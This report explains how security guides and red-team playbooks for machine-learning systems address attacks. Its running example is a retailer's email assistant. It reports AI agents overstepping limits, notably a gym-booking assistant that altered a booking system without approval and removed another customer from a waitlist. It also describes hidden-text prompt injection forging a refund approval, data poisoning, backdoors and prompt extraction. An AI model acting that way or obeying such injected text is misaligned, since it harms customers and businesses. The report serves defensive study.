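# Practical security guidance for machine-learning systems: what it contains, how it is measured and how it is kept up to date

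## The documents, their authors and the attacks they address

Governments, standards bodies and companies publish security guidance for machine-learning systems, which recommends how to build systems that withstand attack, how to test them by attacking them, and what to do when one is compromised. A machine-learning system, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, takes its behaviour from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. In this report, "guidance" includes voluntary guides, codes of practice and formal standards. Each numbered requirement or recommendation in these documents is a provision, and a concrete safeguard that an organisation installs in response is a control. For example, a provision might call for limits on what an AI system can do, and a cap on payments would be a control.

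Secure development guides are for the people who design, build and run a system. National cyber agencies and standards bodies write many of them. The British and US cyber agencies, NCSC and CISA, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with foreign partners in 2023, and ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a European standard, in 2025.

A red-team playbook gives testers ordered steps for one kind of test. A red team consists of people or programs that look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Playbooks come from AI developers, security firms and industry groups such as OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes lists of common software weaknesses.

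An incident response plan sets out who does what before, during and after a security incident. An organisation normally writes its own, often from an agency or industry group's template, and adds playbooks for particular incidents. The plan is written for the staff who have to decide, possibly with incomplete information, whether to shut down a system.

US federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI) since an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Hindustan Times published in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term and does not change older documents, so "SI" in recent US documents refers to the same technologies as "AI" elsewhere.

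### An email assistant that can issue refunds

The attacks are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' emails. The assistant uses a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The retailer rents the model from an AI developer and reaches it over the internet.

When an email passes the spam filter, the retailer's software assembles a single text for the model. It contains the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions), the customer's message, and any relevant passages that a search finds in returns policies and past correspondence. The model can then call separate tools to look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. The system is an agent because it takes actions through tools as well as answering questions.

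The assistant has broad permissions, as new products often do. It can look up any customer's order because the developers gave it one database account for everything. It can also send email to any address, and it can refund up to $200 per order without a person's approval.

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, with what access and to what end. One for this retailer's assistant could start with a dishonest customer who can only send email. The customer orders a $180 coat, receives it, and writes to complain that it never came. The email also contains a second paragraph, in white letters on a white background, in which a supposed supervisor confirms that the courier lost the parcel and instructs the assistant to refund it at once. A member of staff who skims the email sees only the complaint, but the model receives both paragraphs as plain text, together with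 the retailer's own instructions. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, it calls the refund tool with valid credentials, and the payment software accepts the request. The customer keeps the coat and gets the money back without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

### The attacks

The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect injection, where a third party plants the text in something the system will later process. The refund email is closer to indirect injection because the retailer operates the assistant and the customer only writes to it, though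 the customer could also be seen as a user. Prompt injection puts much more than refunds at risk. The taxonomy describes an injected instruction that makes a model inside an email program forward selected messages to the attacker. It also describes a malicious email that makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a worm.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves, so that it later misbehaves. AI developers collect much of their training text from the open web, and some datasets are just lists of web addresses. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its contents before the developer downloads them. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning a fairly small share of a dataset may be enough to plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour the attacker chose. The retailer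 does not train a model, but it keeps a document store, and researchers have shown that a single crafted document in such a store can steer a model's answers. If the retailer's software files old customer emails there automatically, any customer could add such a document by sending an email.

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misjudges it. In well-known cases from computer vision, altered images have led models to classify stop signs as speed limit signs and have sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. The retailer's obvious target is its spam filter, since a fraudster might reword a message until the filter lets it through. This attack produces a wrong classification, whereas the refund email makes the assistant take an action. An attacker might well use evasion to deliver an injection.

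Theft of model weights concerns the AI developer more than the retailer. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. NCSC and CISA warn that an attacker may also reconstruct what a model does without access to the files, by sending it many queries and studying the replies. Attackers using this method have so far recovered parts of large commercial models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used queries to recover one layer of production language models and the previously undisclosed size of their internal representations.

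Training data extraction works because models memorise some of the text they learn from. Researchers first measured this by planting artificial, easily recognised sentences in training data and then trying to extract them. Others later recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence, letting it continue, and feeding the results back in. An attacker who already knows part of a text recovers more of it. If the retailer trained a model further on its old correspondence, attackers could extract customers' addresses the same way. Extracting the model's current input is a different and often easier attack. For some combinations of model and dataset, a handful of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, revealed more than 60% of the hidden prompts.

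A software supply-chain attack reaches a system through something its owner obtained elsewhere. The assistant depends on code libraries, plugins and a rented model, and an attacker who corrupts any of them reaches every company that uses it. Conventional software has this problem too, but models add two risks. A model file can carry code that runs when someone loads it, which is why NCSC and CISA advise developers to treat imported models as untrusted third-party code. A model can also have a backdoor in its weights, even if the file contains no suspicious code. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived both further training by the downstream user and additional safety training.

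### Why ordinary software guidance leaves gaps

Much ordinary security advice applies to the assistant unchanged. The retailer still has to patch its servers and protect its passwords, and NCSC and CISA tell readers to use their guidelines alongside established practice. Restricting the database account's permissions, a measure not specific to AI, would limit the harm from several of the attacks above.

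Flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software because the model's behaviour is learned. When a web form has a flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. The assistant's tendency to act on a forged approval comes from training and is spread across the model's weights rather than written in a line of code, so nobody can simply delete it. Scanners that inspect software for known flaws can catch some problems in model files, but Vassilev and colleagues conclude that finding a poisoned model requires new methods. Learned behaviour can also change when the data, model or prompts change. NCSC and CISA recommend treating major changes to these like new versions of the product, so the retailer has to repeat its tests when the AI developer replaces the model, even if the retailer's own code has not changed.

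Outputs also vary between runs, because systems built on language models usually choose each next fragment of text partly at random. The same email can produce a refund on one run and a refusal on another. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) includes a call for layered defences designed for "non-deterministic systems". If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the refund email works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no refund, while a fraudster who sends it fifty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A single pass or fail is a reasonable result for many conventional software tests, but it is of little use to the retailer here. A more useful measure is the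 attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that reach the attacker's goal.

The most fundamental difference is that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once had the same weakness. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Fixing this required redesigning the network to carry the signals on a separate channel. In an SQL injection attack, which exploits a similar weakness in databases, someone types a command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the surname separately, so the database cannot interpret it as a command.

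Vassilev and colleagues point to the similarity between SQL injection and prompt injection. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, does not dispute the similarity but considers the comparison dangerous because it raises hopes that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. Programmers can enforce a boundary between commands and data in a database, but an LLM has no such boundary and only predicts what follows a sequence of text. Developers can lower the odds of a successful injection by training models to prioritize the developers' instructions, marking untrusted text as data, or trying to detect attacks. David C thinks these measures may never eliminate the risk, and that a company that cannot tolerate what remains may have picked the wrong use for an LLM.

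David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The retailer would not let a stranger operate the refund tool, so a model that has just processed a stranger's email should not operate it either. Applied strictly, the rule removes the feature that made the assistant worth buying. To keep that feature, the retailer needs conventional code outside the model, which the email cannot manipulate, to check the courier's records before any refund is paid.

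### What experts would fund first

A company looking for guidance on AI security has plenty to read but little help in choosing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. They studied which work on AI security deserves effort first. Their study came mainly from RAND, a research institute, and Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI systems.

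The researchers consulted more than 20 experts, though not all in interviews. Five scoping interviews helped them draw up a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 people, half of them from industry and the rest from government and civil society, extended the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts then estimated, in individual interviews, how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team combined the results in one formula:

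cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, on the assumption that all projects with the same aim share the credit equally. Before averaging, the team converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100.

| Priority area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
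| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Incident response frameworks and playbooks | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 |

The three most cost-effective areas in the published ranking are the hub, the red-teaming specifications and the incident response playbooks. Assessment protocols had the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness, but the team listed them under importance because they had also made the top ten there.

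The hub ranked first more because it looked easy and few others were building one than because of its importance. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 3.8 for the hub and about 260 for the deterrence strategy. The hub's importance score also depends heavily on one rating. The reported spread of the converted ratings is possible only if at least one participant gave the hub a 5, and with at most 14 raters, a single 5 contributes at least 7.1 of its 8.75 points. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the averages sensitive to individual judgement.

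The hub would be a curated collection of tools and guidance, with a date of last review on each entry, a warning on outdated ones, and a short "Start here" section for developers who are not security specialists. The retailer's programmers roughly fit that description. The red-teaming item covers only tests of whether AI laboratories could keep a well-funded state from stealing their model weights or sabotaging their work, so a retailer with a refund problem would get little from it directly. Incident response playbooks would divide the work by role. For instance, a company that deploys a model might disable the affected application, while the model's developer revokes access or returns to an earlier version known to be safe.

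Some of the authors stand to gain from these recommendations, and they disclose this at length. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, assessment and auditing, and two of them are co-founders with equity in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, worked on the study while at RAND and is a co-founder of Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND gave the disclosures to independent peer reviewers and asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors' businesses. The invited experts gave the scores, which is some protection against bias. The conflict matters most for the recommendations on red-teaming and assessment, and much less for the one on a free library of documents.

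## What secure development guides ask for

Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the 2023 guidelines led by NCSC and CISA. Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes also contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, in that order. Later guides keep roughly the same order and some of the same headings.

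Within each stage, the agencies describe a well-run organisation in the second person, for example "You know where your assets reside". This style is easy to read, but the statements are hard to check against because they aren't numbered and a reader can't tell which are essential. The agencies mention retiring a system only briefly, in a passage on technical debt (engineering shortcuts that save time now but create more work later).

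NCSC and CISA place most of the responsibility on the provider, meaning whoever puts the system into service under its own name. They reason that users further down the supply chain seldom see enough of a system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell those users about it and advise them how to use the component safely. The retailer with the email assistant is both a user and a provider, since it rents a model from another provider and provides the assistant itself. The agencies wrote mainly for providers like this, which build on models hosted elsewhere.

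### ETSI's roles and wording

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, turned this kind of advice into numbered provisions and assigned them to roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys or maintains one, and a data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One organisation can hold several roles, and the retailer holds all three because it built and runs the assistant and controls the order database and the document store. The company that trained the rented model is also a developer, so the two firms need to agree in their contract who does what under the developer provisions.

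In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to it but can depart from a "should". The standard, EN 304 223, has 13 principles and 72 provisions. The table counts a provision under "shall" if the word appears anywhere in it.

| Phase | Principles | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
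| Design | 1 staff awareness, 2 secure design, 3 threats and risks, 4 human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5 assets, 6 infrastructure, 7 supply chain, 8 documentation, 9 testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11 updates, 12 monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13 disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Forty of the 49 requirements cover design and development, and only three cover maintenance. A company could therefore conform by designing its system carefully, even if it hardly monitors the system once it is running.

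### Design

ETSI first requires security training that covers AI and is tailored to each person's job, with training in secure coding for AI for developers. The organisation then has to decide whether to build the system at all. NCSC and CISA want it to be confident that AI suits the task, and ETSI's provision 5.1.2-1 requires a written assessment of the business need, the security risks and the planned mitigations.

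For the threat model, Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that they consider data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). These examples omit prompt injection. ETSI's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from ordinary software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. A retailer that copied the three examples into a template would analyse threats to a training set it doesn't have and overlook prompt injection through the refund email.

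Provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions, helps most against that email. When an AI system interacts with other systems, it may have only the permissions it needs to function, and the organisation has to assess the risk of each permission. This is least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security. It limits the damage if a model obeys a forged instruction, but does not stop the model from obeying it. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 similarly requires developers to manage the risk from model functions that nobody needs, such as image processing in a model used only for text. The retailer could withhold image attachments from the model, which would remove one place to hide an instruction.

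Provision 5.1.2-2 is harder to take literally. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks. If David C of the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never go away, no system built on a language model fully meets this requirement. ETSI partly concedes this in provision 5.1.3-4 by acknowledging that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. The standard does not define "withstand", but the sensible reading is probably that a successful attack should not do serious harm.

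Four of the five provisions on human oversight under ETSI's principle 4 are optional, containing only "should". The fifth, provision 5.1.4-3, is mandatory when an organisation counts oversight as a safeguard. If the retailer's threat model lists "staff approve large refunds" as a control, the retailer must design, build, verify and maintain technical measures to support that approval, rather than rely only on an instruction in the staff handbook.

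Under provision 5.1.3-2, a developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. By the end of this phase, an organisation should have the written assessment, a threat model and a risk assessment of the system's permissions. It should also have started an audit trail covering its models, datasets and prompts.

### Development

The first product of the development phase is an inventory. ETSI requires all three roles to list their assets and the connections between them, and to track versions. These assets include models, datasets and prompts as well as servers and code. NCSC and CISA also count logs and security assessments as assets, because an attacker can use them to find a system's weaknesses. Organisations need the inventory to limit the permissions of every component and to restore earlier versions, although it doesn't block attacks by itself.

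ETSI asks developers to guard against data poisoning by checking data and inputs and by keeping records. Developers that train on public data have to document where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. They should also record the web address and time of each download. ETSI reasons that poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. The records help developers trace poisoned text, though they do not keep it out. For example, if someone reports that an attacker took over a domain in March, a developer can use these records to check whether it downloaded pages from that domain after the takeover.

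Several provisions deal with supply-chain attacks. Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one, so a customer can detect a swapped or damaged copy. Checking the hash does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer released it, which is one reason provision 5.2.3-3 requires organisations to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. An operator that chooses a poorly documented component has to justify the choice in writing, add mitigating controls and share the justification with end-users. NCSC and CISA add the more practical measure of scanning imported models and running them in isolation.

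ETSI requires separate environments for development and tuning, and proportionate protection of confidential weights, to guard against theft of a model. A developer that lets outsiders query a model over the internet must also apply controls against attacks made through those queries, and ETSI gives the example of limiting the query rate. ETSI recommends, but does not require, checking whether a model's outputs reveal its training data or non-public details of how it works.

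The standard also requires developers to test what they release and operators to test before deployment. It recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and passing the developer's findings to the operator. The company that trained the retailer's model could therefore conform to the standard without showing the retailer its test results, so a careful buyer would ask for them in the contract.

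Besides the inventory, hashes and data records, this phase produces test results, a published policy for outsiders who want to report a vulnerability, and plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts. That seems too weak for systems like the retailer's, where editing a sentence in the prompt can change what the assistant does with money.

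### Deployment, maintenance and end of life

The NCSC and CISA document puts infrastructure, incident planning and pre-release evaluation under deployment, whereas the ETSI document puts them under development. ETSI's deployment phase has a single principle, on communication, which requires operators to tell end-users where their data goes, how to use the system, where it tends to fail, and when a security update changes something. This gives people a chance to keep sensitive material out of a system that might later leak it and to recognise misbehaviour, though it doesn't counter any particular attack.

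NCSC and CISA go further at this stage and suggest giving users fewer choices. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only one available. Where the system needs configuration, the default should protect against common threats. They also want providers to supply good audit logs at no extra charge, so that customers have the evidence they need to investigate an attack.

Maintenance covers updates and monitoring. Developers have to provide security updates "where possible" and have a contingency plan for risks that an update cannot fix. Like NCSC and CISA, ETSI recommends new tests after a major update. Monitoring can reveal attacks that build up slowly, such as poisoning through user feedback or extraction through thousands of queries. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions, but provision 5.4.2-2 only recommends (with "should") that they analyse the logs. An operator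 can therefore conform by storing logs that nobody reads, which would help an investigator after a fraud but do very little to prevent it.

ETSI requires the organisation to involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details at the end of a system's life. It sets similar requirements for transferring a model or training data to someone else. The aim is to prevent training data extraction, which remains possible as long as a copy of the model exists. Neither provision mentions revoking the system's credentials. The retailer would also want to revoke them, because an attacker who took over the unused account could issue refunds.

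### The 2026 guide for agents

ETSI's provisions contain nothing specific to AI agents. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. The guide sorts the risks of agentic AI into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

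Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because the trusted agent took every action. In this pattern, which security specialists call a "confused deputy", someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The refund email works the same way. The agencies give an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

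Design and configuration risks come from how a system's parts fit together. A typical mistake is to check permissions only when the system starts and keep relying on that result. In one scenario involving an agent that sorts customer support tickets, an attacker takes over a scheduling component, exploits the cached permissions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

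Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways and agents that attackers manipulate. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. In August 2026 ASD's ACSC linked this category to a case reported by ABC News that involved no attacker. An AI assistant whose user wanted a place in a gym class altered the Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

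Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. When one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it, the error spreads. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which makes it easy for a malicious toolmaker to get them to use a harmful tool. Accountability risks arise when several agents have each made part of a decision and investigators later have to reconstruct it from long, repetitive and fragmented logs.

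The categories overlap quite a bit. The agencies' example of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs security patches and, at the request of a malicious insider, also deletes the firewall logs. It can delete them because the company gave it write access to almost everything, which is a privilege problem. The overlap matters little if readers use the categories as prompts for a threat model rather than sort each incident into exactly one.

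The guide has 108 practices across the life cycle: 14 for design, 34 for development, 23 for deployment and 37 for operation. Another 14 concern future risks, and an appendix lists 18 ordinary security measures to have in place first. About a third of the life-cycle practices concern a running system, whereas ETSI's maintenance phase has 8 provisions out of 72. This difference makes sense because an agent can do damage at any time, so its operator has to control and watch it continuously.

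Many of the practices are concrete:

- Give each agent its own identity, and keep a register of the agents that are allowed to run.
- Restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs.
- Let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never the agent.

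Other practices are too difficult for most companies. Few retailers, for example, could use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to follow the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. The agencies do not rank the practices, so a small team gets no help choosing between these and the easier ones. The agencies also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. The guide doesn't warn that if the second agent reads the same email, the same hidden paragraph may fool it too.

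Their most important advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler tool would do or whether the task needs doing at all. Organisations should give agents little access and autonomy at first and extend both in stages. Taken strictly, this advice rules out the retailer's assistant, which handles customers' personal data and pays out money. But the same guide contains controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval on top of agreement between several agents, and the agencies note that organisations already use agents in critical infrastructure and defence. They presumably expect many readers not to follow the advice strictly.

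A more serious difficulty with the staged approach is that it relies on tests the agencies themselves distrust. They want continuous evaluation to determine when an agent gets more freedom and when it loses some. Elsewhere in the guide, they warn that the results of current evaluations can change with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, with gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". It is safer for a company to extend powers whose misuse it can reverse, such as drafting a reply, and to be slower with payments.

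### OWASP, Google and Singapore

OWASP's lists rank risks rather than following the life cycle, which suits a programmer who wants to know what to fix now. The entry closest to the retailer's problem is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which traces harmful actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises a person's email using a plugin that can also send messages, so an injected instruction can make the assistant forward sensitive mail to an attacker. To prevent this, the developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, log in with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every message.

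OWASP also separates measures that prevent this harm from measures, such as logging and rate limits, that only reduce it. One preventive measure is to have the system that receives a request, rather than the language model, decide whether to allow it. The broader guides make the same recommendation less directly.

In the August 2026 edition of the OWASP list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's account of the new list, says that practitioners' votes make up three quarters of the ranking and incident data one quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite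 Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but some successful injections may also go unreported. For example, a retailer that lost $180 to a hidden paragraph would probably record a disputed refund and never report a vulnerability.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a separate list for agents, appeared in December 2025. It ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges. It also covers poisoned memory, where text planted in one session affects later ones, and polished explanations that persuade a human to approve something harmful. According to Invicti, the older list treats the model as a component of an application and the newer one treats it as an actor with tools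 and memory; the retailer's assistant fits both descriptions.

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as a conceptual guide that was not tied to any particular technology. Curry and Chuvakin (2025) write in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* that customers then asked how to put it into practice. Google responded with a technical paper that turns the controls into steps on its own cloud service, which makes the detail more useful to Google's customers than to others. For agents, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) concentrates on two risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. It recommends that every agent have a clearly identified human controller, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. The approach combines fixed rules in ordinary software with defences that rely on a model's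 reasoning.

In 2024, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published Guidelines that set out principles and a Companion Guide that offers controls for putting them into practice. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) extends both documents to agents. Its measures are voluntary, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes.

### Common ground

Four practices recur in all three government and standards documents, in increasing detail.

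| Practice | NCSC and CISA, 2023 | ETSI, 2025 | ASD's ACSC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Know where models, data, prompts and logs are | List all assets and their connections | Keep registers of agents and third-party components |
| Least privilege | Restrict the actions that AI components can trigger | Grant only necessary permissions and assess their risk | Check authorisation on every request; use short-lived credentials |
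| Supply-chain checks | Vet suppliers; scan and isolate imported models | Justify weak components in writing; repeat evaluations | Allow only approved tools and versions |
| Logging | Record inputs; protect the logs | Record actions; analysis recommended | Record tool calls and privilege changes; watch in real time |

The guides differ largely because they were written for different readers. NCSC and CISA wanted a text that many governments could endorse and any provider could read. ETSI wrote for organisations that may have to show others that they conform, which is why its standard uses numbering and is careful with the word "shall". The 2026 guide is for governments, critical infrastructure and companies that already have security staff. A small company could reasonably start with OWASP's entry on excessive agency, which is short and specific, then use ETSI's standard to find what it has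 missed.

### The email assistant, redesigned

Six areas of ETSI's standard, supplemented by the other guides, would change the retailer's assistant considerably.

The first change, under provision 5.1.2-6, limits the assistant's permissions. The assistant no longer uses one database account for everything. When an email arrives, ordinary code identifies the customer and gives the lookup tool access to only that customer's orders. Fraudsters can forge a sender's address, so the code asks the customer to log in before the assistant reveals anything private. The reply tool no longer has an address field and can write only to the address on the customer's account. An injected instruction to send someone else's order history to a stranger now fails because the assistant can neither fetch the history nor choose the recipient.

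Refunds need a different solution, since the assistant has a legitimate reason to request them. The $200 limit would not have stopped the fraud, because the coat cost $180. The assistant may now only propose a refund. The payment software checks the courier's record and pays automatically if it confirms that the parcel was lost. If the record shows that the parcel was delivered, a member of staff decides. Because the retailer now counts this person as a safeguard, provision 5.1.4-3 requires the retailer to verify that the approval step works. The approval screen should therefore show the courier's record and the full plain text that the model received, including the white text. If the screen showed only the formatted email and the assistant's confident summary, the claim would look honest to the approver.

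Provision 5.2.1-4.1 calls for checks on data and inputs. The retailer's software can remove text that a human reader would not see, which stops the attack in this particular email. A fraudster could then write the false approval in visible text, so the check is useful only alongside the other controls. The retailer also stops filing customers' emails in the document store automatically. Instead, a member of staff selects useful examples, which makes it much harder for a customer to poison the store.

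The inventory under provision 5.2.1-1 is tedious to compile but quickly useful. It lists the model's version, the system prompt, the document store, the tools and each tool's credentials. Anyone who compiled it for the original design would have noticed that three tools shared one powerful database account. The retailer can also use it to see when something has changed. If the AI developer replaces the model, under provision 5.2.3-3 the retailer repeats its evaluations, including many runs of the refund email, before switching over.

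The retailer logs each email, the passages the search retrieved, every tool call and the courier's answer. The assistant's account cannot alter these logs, as ASD's ACSC recommends. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires only the logging. The retailer should also follow the optional provision 5.4.2-2 and have someone regularly check the logs for refunds on delivered parcels and for customers who repeatedly report missing coats.

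Finally, the retailer introduces the assistant in stages. For the first weeks, the assistant drafts replies and staff send them. It then answers questions about order status by itself, and only later proposes refunds. At each stage, staff can switch off a single tool and do its work by hand. This gives the retailer a simple way to return to a known good state, as provision 5.2.1-3.1 recommends.

None of this prevents the model from treating the hidden paragraph as true. The assistant may still email the customer that a supervisor has approved the refund. The retailer would then have to explain the email, but the payment software would not have refunded the coat.

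## What red-team playbooks contain

The retailer's new design should stop a customer from getting a refund on a coat that arrived, but nobody has yet tried to get around it. A red team would try, and red-team playbooks describe how to organise the attempt, from getting permission to checking the fixes.

Written methods for testing generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, are recent. In June 2024, a project proposal, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative* (2024), described the practice as "still a black art". OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), published in January 2025, is an introductory text, with practical procedures promised for later papers. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* followed in 2026 and sets out a method in eight phases. It is available on the project page, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor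 that contributed to the manual, announced in July that it was open for public comment.

Three other organisations published playbooks in 2025. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, published the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025).

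| Playbook | Main readers | Most useful part | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP guide, 2025 | Security staff, engineers and executives | Four areas to test: model, safeguards around it, whole system, live use | Introductory |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025 | Other red teams | A scheme for describing attacks, with five cases | No step-by-step procedure |
| Huang, 2025 | Experienced testers of agents | 12 categories of tests for agents | No threat modelling, ranking of risks or repair |
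| Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025 | Managers who develop or provide AI systems | 15 steps from approval to follow-up | Concentrates on prompt attacks |
| OWASP manual, 2026 | Practising testers | Turns successful attacks into permanent tests | Still open for comment in July 2026 |

A company that has never run a red-team exercise would benefit most from the Japanese guide, because it covers the administrative work that the other guides mostly skip.

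### Scope and permission

An engagement starts with a proposal to management that covers the system, purpose, team, timetable and cost. Once management agrees, the team collects system diagrams and finds out who supplies each component.

The supplier affects how much the testers can see. In a white-box test they know the system's internal design, in a black-box test they know nothing about it, and in a grey-box test they know part of it. The retailer can show testers its own code and system prompt but not the internals of the rented model, so one engagement can be white-box for some components and black-box for others. The AI developer's terms of use may also limit the number of requests or forbid tests that could overload the service.

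The team also has to choose whether to test the live system or a copy. Attacks on the live system can slow it down for real customers, and if it learns from its inputs, the testers' poisoned data may stay in it. Testing a copy avoids these problems, though the results may differ from the live system's. If the retailer hires an outside firm, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises a contract that covers confidential information, prohibits subcontracting and specifies who is liable for damage.

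Before the first attack, everyone agrees whom to call if something breaks and what conditions would stop the testing. They also have to prepare for a real attack during the exercise, because staff could easily mistake it for part of the test. When testing begins, the testers have an approved plan, an environment with accounts, and an emergency procedure.

### The threat model

The team builds the threat model from the system diagrams. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends doing this in a workshop. Testers point out where they see weaknesses and what an attacker could do there. Technical staff judge whether each attack is feasible and how far the damage would spread, and managers estimate the effect on the business. The workshop produces a set of risk scenarios, and the team keeps those where the attack has a high chance of success or would have a large impact.

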